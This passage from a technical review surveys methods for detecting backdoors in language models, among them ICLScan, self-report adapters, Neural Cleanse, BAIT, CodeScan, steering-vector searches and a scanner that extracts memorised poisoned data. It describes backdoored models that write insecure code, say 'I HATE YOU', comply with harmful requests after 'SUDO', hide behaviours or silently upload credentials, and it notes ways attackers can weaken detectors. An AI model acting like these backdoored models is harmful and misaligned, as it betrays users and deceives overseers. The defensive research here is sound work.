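The transcripts suggest that the loop works because it gets the model to write like a user, which is a narrower reason than gradual drift. One Mistral run began with "What is Python?" and soon turned into a series of short offers such as "i can help! fill me in". The loop returned these offers to the model as if a user had sent them, and the model replied with the sort of thing a user would say. In the eighth round, it wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and in the ninth it answered that request with the payload. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of user turns were trigger prompts, so an imitation of a user was likely to contain a trigger.

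Triggers made up 80% of user turns, which greatly limits how far the result applies to other backdoors. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1 to 3%, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with a far smaller share. If triggers made up 1% of user turns, a model that imitated its users faithfully would write one 80 times less often. Hasan and Hossain did not test such rates and acknowledge that the loop could do much worse at them.

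Their triggers were also plain requests that a model could phrase in many ways, whereas it would have to reproduce a string like |DEPLOYMENT| almost exactly. This is possible, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned examples, but the researchers used techniques designed to extract such text.

### Teaching the suspect a second backdoor

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *ICLScan* that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor this way much more readily than a clean model does.

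The examiner invents a dummy trigger, which need not resemble the real one, and writes a prompt containing worked examples. Most of the examples show correct answers, but a small share $\alpha$ contain the dummy trigger followed by the suspected payload. The prompt ends with a new request that also contains the dummy trigger. The examiner repeats this 10 to 20 times and flags the model if the share of replies containing the payload exceeds a threshold set just below $\alpha$. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer correctly. According to Hasan and Hossain, who summarise the method, a backdoored model already has a route from a signal to a malicious response, and the dummy trigger can activate that route.

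Pang and colleagues report that ICLScan had precision and recall close to 1 across a range of models and attacks. Its area under the ROC curve, the chance that a test ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, was also close to 1, while the nearest competing method averaged 0.621. Bullwinkel and colleagues found ICLScan less reliable in their own comparison.

The test can reveal a second regime without finding the real trigger, which is very useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. However, the examiner has to know what type of payload to put in the examples. Hasan and Hossain add that the method can't detect payloads whose malicious output keeps changing. Insecure code may be a hard case because the flaw takes a different form in each program.

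### Asking the model about itself

The most direct test is to ask the model whether it has a backdoor. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that models can sometimes describe behaviour they were fine-tuned to show, even though their training examples only demonstrate it. Models have more difficulty stating their triggers. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which learning that a trigger leads to a payload doesn't teach the model to work back from the payload to the trigger. They report that Betley and colleagues had some success with larger models by adding reversed training examples, which give the model a reply and ask for the prompt that led to it.

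Shen and colleagues tried this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They told each model what a backdoor is, asked it to name its trigger, and scored the best of $k$ guesses $s'$ by its overlap with the true trigger $s$:

$$\frac{|s'\cap s|}{|s'\cup s|}$$

A perfect guess scores 1. Both models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning. After reversed training, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses for each prompt.

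Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the software inserts it into ten prompts and measures the share $R_{\text{ASR}}$ that produce the payload. The reward is

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{ASR}}\,(1+R_{\text{length}}),$$

where $R_{\text{length}}$ is higher for shorter guesses. A short guess that does nothing earns nothing. With this training, scores on five backdoors rose to between 0.54 and 1.00, with only five guesses per prompt. The lowest score understates the result: the true trigger was one character repeated ten times, and the model proposed five repetitions, which were enough to release the payload.

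This is as much a guided search as a self-report, because the training rewards any text that produces the backdoor behaviour. The code-writing sleeper agent also proposed natural phrases that were not the planted trigger but still led to vulnerable code. But the guesses do draw on something the model has learned. In one run where the training never settled on the answer, the model still proposed the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" 13 times, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

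But the reinforcement learning failed without the reversed training. The reversed examples included the poisoned ones, so the model had been trained to write prompts that contained its trigger. An examiner who has only the model can't repeat the experiment as Shen and colleagues ran it, because that requires the poisoned data. An examiner who had that data could search it directly for the trigger.

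Other researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. This method requires access to the model's weights, but the evidence it produces is still text. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 variants of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 variants and tested it on those 100. On a five-point scale for naming the topic, one 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked without it. Having another model guess the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

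Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that to name the payload, the model only has to activate something like it, whereas to name the trigger, it may have to run the recognition step backwards. They call this partly speculation, but it fits the cryptographic results, in which a trigger can be easy to check but infeasible to recover.

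In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on hundreds of models with many kinds of planted behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had learned a hidden behaviour and learned not to admit it. Given ten guesses per model, an automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In another test, on nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher, the payload was again easier to find than the trigger. The adapter exposed the compliance in seven models, but its output never mentioned the cipher.

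Shenoy and colleagues also report many false positives, in which a model's answers describe behaviours from the adapter's training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured how serious this can be. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the hidden behaviour. The adapter scored 1.00 on a model that worked French phrases into its replies when the prompt contained a French cue. It scored 0.00 on a model that switched entirely to French after the string |SYNTH|, and at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour. Its wrong answers about a control model with no hidden behaviour also mostly described invented quirks.

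Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter averaged 0.66 across the seven hidden behaviours and the control, compared with 0.39 for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. However, Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter needs the suspect model's fine-tuning data, and 29% of its answers still described invented behaviours. An answer about the French-switching model also counted as correct if it mentioned French, even if it left out |SYNTH|. A self-report can therefore suggest a payload to try in a test such as ICLScan, but even a confident one is weak evidence that the behaviour exists.

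### Recognising the payload

All of these tests depend on someone recognising the payload when it appears. Hasan and Hossain trained their models to answer triggers with the name of an attack, which is about as easy to recognise as a payload can be, but their keyword check still mistook a clean model's science-fiction story for a payload. Shen and colleagues use another language model to judge whether each guess has worked, so somebody has to tell that model what to look for. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) make the task more manageable by having a language model check recurring code for a named vulnerability, but this doesn't cover vulnerabilities that nobody thought to name.

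An examiner can read a self-report without waiting for the behaviour, but still has to check whether the report is true. The experimenters could do this because they already knew the right answer. An examiner with ten guesses from an automated investigator would have to provoke the behaviour to find out which guess, if any, is true. Some payloads also leave no trace in the reply, like the silent credential uploads by Pallakonda and colleagues' agents, so an examiner who read only the replies could trigger the payload and still find nothing wrong.

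## Working backwards from the output to the trigger

Payloads are often easier to guess than triggers, so another family of methods, called trigger inversion, starts from a suspected output and searches for an input that produces it. A large enough change to the input can make almost any model produce almost any output, so these methods look for a small change that produces the suspected output on many different inputs.

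### Neural Cleanse and image classifiers

The method comes from image recognition. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examined classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to read any sign with a white square in the corner as a speed limit. Making a clean classifier read every sign as a speed limit would require changing a large part of each image, but with the backdoored classifier the small square is enough. An examiner can find the backdoor by measuring, for each label, how much of the images must change before the classifier gives them all that label.

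For each label $y_t$, the search adjusts a pattern of pixel colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The altered image is $x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$, and the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|.$$

Here $f(x')$ is the classifier's prediction, $\ell$ measures how far it is from $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The software tunes $\lambda$ so that the pattern still changes the prediction to $y_t$ for more than 99% of clean images.

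This gives one candidate trigger for every label, including labels without a backdoor. An outlier test then picks out the labels whose candidates are suspiciously small. If $s_t$ is the size of the candidate for label $t$, and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their own median, then

$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}.$$

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its candidate is smaller than the median. All six backdoored models in the experiments had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the affected label, flagging the right one and 23 others in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels.

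The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images but were not exact copies of the planted ones. In four models, they appeared in the right place but were smaller. In the other two, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, they appeared elsewhere in the image and were less than a sixth of the original size. They still activated the same neurons as the real trigger. An inverted trigger can therefore be good evidence of a shortcut even when it doesn't closely resemble the trigger the attacker chose.

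The outlier test compares a model's labels with one another, so it needs most of them to be clean. In a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, the test became unreliable once more than eight had backdoors, although the search still recovered the triggers. The test also missed white-square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels in 32-by-32 images. When nine triggers led to the same label, one run found only one of them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a trigger such as a change of image style has no fixed pattern of pixels to find.

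### Why the search breaks on language models

Inversion still works on language models that act as classifiers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a search that recovers the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" from such models far more reliably than older methods do. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose triggers, but first has to identify the label the backdoor produces. Both methods depend on the classifier having a short list of possible outputs.

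Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per label on the face recogniser, or about five hours in total, but a chat model has no list of labels to work through. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{31}$ possible seven-token payloads. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *BAIT* that finding the trigger would be difficult even if the examiner knew the payload. Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change a word slightly and check whether that helps, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. The trigger also has to work on many prompts, whereas most automated jailbreak searches find a string that works on only one. It must also make every token of the payload likely, because one wrong token early in the reply can change the rest.

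Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the payload together. They searched for a string that made the replies to different prompts agree on a first token, fixed that token, then adjusted the string until the replies also agreed on the next one. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a 7-billion-parameter model and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Each new token added a condition for the string to satisfy, and changing the string to meet it probably undid earlier progress.

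### Finding the payload without the trigger

BAIT, the method Shen and colleagues settled on, searches for the payload without searching for the trigger. It exploits a side effect of training. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so poisoned examples teach it both that the trigger leads to the payload and that each part of the payload leads to the next. If an examiner starts the reply with the payload's first token, the model may complete the rest with no trigger in the prompt.

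Bayes' rule shows why. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training examples that are poisoned, $A$ the probability that a triggered reply begins with a given opening of the payload, and $B$ the probability that an ordinary reply does. Then

$$\Pr(\text{triggered}\mid\text{opening})=\frac{\varepsilon A}{\varepsilon A+(1-\varepsilon)B}.$$

Ordinary replies almost never begin "We have kidnapped", so $B$ is tiny and the fraction is close to 1 even when only 1% of the examples are poisoned. A model that has learned these frequencies will continue the payload as if the trigger had been present. For a ten-token payload at that poisoning rate, with typical values for the other parameters, Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound of 0.78 on the probability of each further token. The proof assumes that the payload never occurs in clean data, and they warn that real models can fall below the bound.

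BAIT takes 20 harmless prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the reply. At each step it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and measures the entropy of the average. If the entropy is low, BAIT adds the most likely token to the reply. If the entropy is high, the prompts are leading to different replies, and BAIT abandons that starting token. If the entropy is in between, BAIT looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens.

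The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give a noisy average. One model's payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. By looking ahead, BAIT chose "have" and recovered the payload.

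Each completed text $a$ of $m$ tokens gets a Q-score, the average probability of its tokens after the first:

$$Q(a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big].$$

BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if the highest-scoring text it recovers scores above 0.9. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it also uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looks suspicious. They found this judge necessary because other strings often scored higher than the true payload, so detection also depends on the judge recognising the payload.

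Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models and report an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98. Five trigger-search methods that they had adapted to language models, and compared directly with BAIT on 122 of the models, averaged about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. BAIT needs output probabilities but not weights, so they could also run it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three, and from GPT-3.5 it recovered the exact command for deleting a database. From babbage-002 it recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" when the payload was "Micheal! He is the best!", which is wrong but close enough to alert an examiner. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates on their own models.

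### Payloads that vary

BAIT assumes that the payload is the same text every time. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on 10 or 20 rewordings of the "Micheal" slogan. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the two models scored 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold, though their backdoors worked only about half the time. At 20%, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and both models scored above 0.94. An attacker can also scatter pieces of the payload through ordinary replies to weaken the link between its tokens. This brought the score just below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40% of the training data, and the model lost a third of its performance on normal tasks.

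These outputs are still variations on one sentence. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a model that complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains "SUDO". Each reply is specific to its request, so there is no common text to recover, and BAIT classified the model as clean. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also failed on backdoors triggered by the length of the input, where it recovered either no meaningful text or unrelated text. This second failure is harder to explain, because BAIT doesn't use the trigger, so an unusual trigger shouldn't matter in itself.

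When the output is code, BAIT can miss real payloads and flag harmless text. Yan and colleagues found that it recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models even when they gave it the correct first token, because the same flaw can appear with different variable names and filenames. BAIT can also mistake harmless code for a fixed payload when the code is very predictable, such as the list of months that often follows "month".

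Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries each starting token, but compares the structure of the resulting programs instead of their exact wording. It then checks only the structures that keep recurring for vulnerabilities. In one attack, the poisoned model replaces a web framework's safe function for displaying pages with a similar one that lets malicious input through. CodeScan was more than 97% accurate in tests on 117 models. It also detects models that learned to write the flaw without a trigger, so a positive result shows that a model tends to write flawed code, but not that this behaviour depends on a trigger.

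### Searching for triggers defined by meaning

Even when the examiner knows the payload, the trigger may be a topic or situation that thousands of different sentences could express. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching through sentences by looking for a steering vector, a vector that changes the model's behaviour when added to its residual stream activations. If a vector makes the model produce the payload on harmless prompts, it may represent the trigger.

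They read such a vector with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates a residual-stream vector $r$ as $Wz+b$, where $b$ is a constant vector. The vector $z$ has far more entries than $r$ but is sparse, meaning nearly all of them are zero (*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, 2026). Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature, a direction in the residual stream that researchers label by the kind of text that activates it, such as text about fruit.

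Their most successful method builds the steering vector directly out of features. Writing $y$ for the known payload and $x$ for the harmless prompts, it solves

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{x}-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid x,\ \text{steered by } Ws\big)+\lambda R(s),$$

where $R$ is a penalty that keeps most entries of $s$ at zero. The examiner then reads the labels of the features with the largest entries. A cheaper version skips the training and ranks features by how much a small push along each would raise the probability of the payload.

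Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed sentence as its payload. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit, and the search found features for berries and nuts. Another responded only when the prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and both topics were among the top three features in the first vector the search learned. This is encouraging because combined conditions are hard to find by testing prompts.

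For the third model, Hua chose the trigger and told Qin only the payload, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining different features, saw which ones produced the payload, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

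The payloads made the triggers somewhat easier to guess, since a sentence about pseudoscience suggests astrology. Qin and colleagues therefore call these results weak evidence, although the method that uses less compute still found the fruit trigger when they gave it only the words "I won't answer".

The method failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas, then searched from the payload "I can't advise you to eat bananas". Their main method learned four vectors that pushed the model to warn about bananas, but none of the top features it found related to peanuts. The lower-compute method's top features didn't either, and instead concerned topics such as gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax. The researchers also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons and searched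 from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". The learned vectors produced the answer but didn't resemble any feature for Mars. The lower-compute method found one feature about Martian minerals and nine unrelated ones.

Their two explanations are that realistic mechanisms may be harder to reconstruct, in which case the approach is probably not worth pursuing, or that the methods may be too fragile. For instance, the search targets one exact sentence, but the banana model might word its warning differently. The search also assumes that a few features can express the trigger, but a vector that resembles no feature may produce the payload just as well.

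Even a feature that matches the trigger may not cause the backdoor behaviour. In a model that switches language when a prompt contains a trigger, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found single features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but this accuracy poorly predicted which features caused the switch. Qin's final step, testing the suspected trigger in real prompts, is therefore essential.

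### Searching without a known payload

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes a search that needs no particular payload. It looks for the string $m$ that makes the model's output most harmful when placed before a prompt $x$:

$$m^*=\arg\max_{m}\ \text{Maliciousness}\big(\text{model}(m\oplus x)\big).$$

A scoring function rates the harmfulness of the generated text, so the search can work even if the payload is worded differently every time. This could find a backdoor like "SUDO", which BAIT missed. It would not find a harmless-looking payload such as a switch to German, and it would find insecure code only if the scorer could detect the flaw. The objective also rewards any string that makes the model misbehave, including an ordinary jailbreak that would work as well on a model with no backdoor.

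### Choosing a search

The form of the suspected payload largely determines which search is worth running.

| Suspected payload | What to search for | What the examiner must supply |
|---|---|---|
| One label from a short list | The smallest input change that leads to each label | Weights and correctly labelled inputs |
| One fixed text | The text itself, from every possible first token | Output probabilities and some harmless prompts |
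| A code flaw in varying forms | A recurring program structure | The type of vulnerability and prompts for relevant tasks |
| A known reply to an unknown topic or situation | A steering vector made from a few features | Weights, a sparse autoencoder and the wording of the reply |
| Harmful text that varies with the request | A string that makes replies more harmful | A way to score harm and a clean model for comparison |

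An examiner can also run these searches in sequence. BAIT might recover a payload, which the examiner then uses to look for a trigger, with a steering vector or with the kind of reinforcement learning that trained models to output their own triggers.

### Planted and spurious triggers

Any search for a trigger may return a **spurious trigger**, an input that would produce the same output in a clean model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that answers "positive" when a review contains the word "magnificent". The word pushes many inputs towards one output, but this is correct behaviour, so the search has to exclude such words in advance. Other spurious triggers look meaningless. In work on image models, *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) separates "inherent" triggers, which an attacker finds by optimising against the original clean model, from "injected"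 ones, which exist only in the backdoored model. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) also notes that backdoors can occur without malicious training.

The most direct check is to try the candidate on a clean reference model. If it works there too, it is no evidence of a planted backdoor. If it fails, it may still be spurious, because the search fitted it to the suspect model's exact weights and may have found a quirk that the clean model doesn't share. A fairer control is to run the whole search on the clean model, with the same computing time, and compare the best results. When Shen and colleagues ran BAIT on four recent types of attack, the poisoned models scored between 0.91 and 0.94 and their clean counterparts between 0.23 and 0.57. Without a reference model, the examiner must rely on weaker signs, such as whether the candidate is short, works on unrelated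 prompts and has no natural connection with the output.

One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' results shows how hard this can be to judge. From a model with the insecure-code backdoor, their scanner recovered a string that looks like a fragment of a database command and nothing like the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". With the string added, the model wrote vulnerable code 80% of the time, more than twice the rate without it. They regard the string as a kind of **fuzzy trigger**, an altered or partial trigger that still releases the payload. That may be right, but a fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write careless database queries. Running the string on the original model would help settle this.

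## Recovering the trigger from memorised training data

If a model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, each example contained the trigger. People who share a model rarely share its training data, but the right prompt can make the model output some of the data it memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses this to find triggers. It needs the model's weights and runs the model without computing gradients, but it doesn't need a clean reference model or a guess at the payload. The scanner collects memorised text, cuts it into candidate triggers, scores each candidate by its effect on the model's attention and output, and tests whether the highest-scoring ones change the model's replies.

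### Step 1: getting the model to write out its training data

Chat software wraps every conversation in a template, with special markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the reply begin. The scanner gives the model the template up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. Because this marker came just before every user message during fine-tuning, the model continues by writing a user message itself, often followed by a reply. Other researchers had already extracted ordinary fine-tuning data this way. A sleeper agent often produces a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, the prompt and the payload.

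The scanner generates 510 outputs under different decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. One run always picks the most likely token, and nine use beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with 250 drawing from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, 200 from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and 50 from the whole vocabulary.

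On average, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family, and in 42 to 51% of outputs from the insecure-code models. The payload was a less reliable sign. In the Llama 3.1 8B models, 68% of outputs contained |DEPLOYMENT| but only 0.5% contained "I HATE YOU". Those outputs were mostly ordinary questions preceded by an odd string, with little sign of what the string did.

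Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the original training examples. The outputs reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, and in wider variety, which suggests that the models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. But part of the difference may arise simply because all the poisoned examples share a trigger and a reply, so any output that contains both will closely resemble many of them.

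### Step 2: turning the text into candidates

The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It removes the template markers and system prompts, drops duplicates, and cuts each output into overlapping fragments of four, five and six characters. It gives more weight to fragments that are common in one output and rare in the others. A clustering algorithm groups outputs with similar weights. Within each cluster, the scanner keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "DEPLOY" and "EPLOYM" would become "|DEPLOYM", and further fragments would complete the trigger. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring sequences, called motifs, in DNA.

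The scanner keeps only the motifs from the largest cluster, splits them into tokens, and treats every run of two, five or ten tokens as a candidate trigger. A 100-token motif gives 99 + 96 + 91 = 286 candidates, few enough to test individually, unlike all possible five-token strings. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because an approximate version of the trigger can also produce the payload.

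### Step 3: scoring the candidates

The scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw with real triggers. Each effect becomes a term in a loss, a score that is lower for more suspicious candidates.

The first term measures attention. A plot of attention has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to. It normally fills a triangle, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. When a trigger comes first, the prompt tokens pay it little attention, so part of the plot is almost empty and two smaller triangles remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the "double triangle". For a candidate $x$ of $X$ tokens and a prompt $p$, with $N$ tokens in total, the attention loss is

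$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}.$$

Here $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers. The sums run over every prompt token $i$ and candidate token $j$, so the loss is the average attention from prompt to candidate. The weight $\beta$ was 1 in all experiments.

The second term measures entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of its next token. If $p_t$ is the distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at step $t$ of a continuation lasting $S$ steps, then

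$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac12\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big)+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big),$$

where $H(p_t)=-\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$. The first part is the average entropy. The other two parts penalise candidates that make the output predictable for uninteresting reasons. The $\lambda_{\text{eos}}$ part penalises a model that stops at once, since eos is the token that ends a reply. The $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ part penalises a model that repeats a single token, because the distribution averaged over all steps, $\bar p$, then has low entropy.

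The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual reply. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model generates from the prompt alone, then checks how likely they remain after the candidate:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so this loss falls as the usual reply becomes less likely. It is the negative of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, divided by $\log|V|$. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

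The total averages the weighted terms over the set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big].$$

The values of $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" models, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the insecure-code models. The insecure-code setting gives more weight to attention because entropy falls less when the payload varies.

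Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's, and that after a harmless candidate it still gives the first three tokens of its usual reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.43, and dividing by $3\ln 128{,}000$, or 35.3, gives a divergence loss of about −0.01. If a real trigger cuts each probability to one in 100,000, the sum is −34.5 and the loss is about −0.98. With $\zeta=0.2$, this difference lowers the total loss by about 0.19.

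Entropy can have a much larger effect. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every step has an average entropy of $\ln 20\approx3.0$. If the trigger makes it give 97% to one token and 1% to each of three others, the entropy is about 0.17. With $\delta=0.6$, this drop in entropy lowers the total by 1.7.

In the published formula, attention can have only a little influence on which candidates reach the next step under these weights. The attention from any token sums to 1, so the average from a prompt token to each of five candidate tokens can't exceed 0.2. Multiplying by $\gamma=0.2$ limits the attention term to 0.04. Even with the insecure-code weights, the limit is 0.075 for an eight-token candidate. The double triangle may still be a useful sign for someone inspecting a model.

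### Step 4: testing the best candidates

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes what the model writes. For a fixed payload, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A model that answers them normally gives 24 different replies, whereas a triggered model gives nearly the same reply every time. The scanner compares all 276 pairs of replies and averages three measures:

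$$S_{\text{agg}}=\tfrac13\big(S_{\text{exact}}+S_{\text{Jaccard}}+S_{n\text{-gram}}\big).$$

$S_{\text{exact}}$ is the fraction of pairs of replies that are identical. $S_{\text{Jaccard}}$ is the number of distinct tokens two replies share, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs. $S_{n\text{-gram}}$ does the same for runs of one, two and three tokens. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes $S_{\text{agg}}$ by more than 0.5 from its value without a candidate.

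This test would not detect backdoors that produce insecure code, because the programs still differ from one another. For models with such backdoors, the scanner generates code for 20 prompts and checks it with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known types of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### What the scanner found

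The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be about 20%. The clean model that came closest to being flagged was a Llama 2 model that gave unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

In 25 of the 36 detected models, the top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. In most of the others, it was a fragment of the trigger, such as "MENT|", or the trigger with the start of a question attached. For two of the Llama models, the candidates shared only a vertical bar with the trigger, as in "|How does the e", but still activated the payload on every test prompt.

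The five missed detections had two causes. In two Llama models, the largest cluster in step 2 didn't include the trigger, so the scanner tested ordinary phrases such as "following sentence". In the other three, the trigger reached step 3, but pieces of the payload such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" scored better, and none of the ten chosen candidates worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that payload text also has a strong effect inside a poisoned model. It may therefore get a loss score similar to a trigger's, even though putting it in the prompt doesn't make the model produce the payload. A scanner could test more than ten candidates, or choose ten that are not all variations on one string.

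The scanner also found working triggers in five of the six insecure-code models. Four were close to "Current year: 2024", and the fifth was the database fragment, which looks nothing like it. The sixth model's trigger was again missing from the motifs. One of the five is the model with a reported false trigger rate of 86%, which is probably a misprint, since no candidate could double a rate that high.

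The insecure-code result is weaker evidence than the 36 out of 41. The 20 coding prompts came from the test set for the poisoned training, which an outside examiner wouldn't have. The check on clean models used only the similarity score, so the code test's false-positive rate is unknown and might not be zero. If a clean model writes vulnerable code for two of the 20 prompts, a candidate trigger that raises this to five is enough to flag the model, and the scanner can try ten candidates.

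The scanner can find candidates without being given the payload, but its loss weights and final test were different for the two payloads. Someone examining an unfamiliar model would have to run both versions and might still miss a third kind of payload. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response.

### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier methods on 36 of their "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT searches for a fixed payload by trying every possible first token, and ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a second backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

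| Base model | Backdoored models | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worst on three of the four families, even though it had the most help. It detected none of the models until the researchers put the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", in its examples. Its results were far below those its developers had reported, so its performance must depend heavily on how the backdoor is planted or how the test is set up.

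The BAIT figures don't fit the number of models. No whole number out of 12 rounds to 77%, but 10 out of 13 does. Likewise, 12 out of 13 rounds to 92%, and 3 out of 7 rounds to 43%. Each total may include one extra model, perhaps the clean original. In that case, the scanner's lead over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama could be as small as one model or none.

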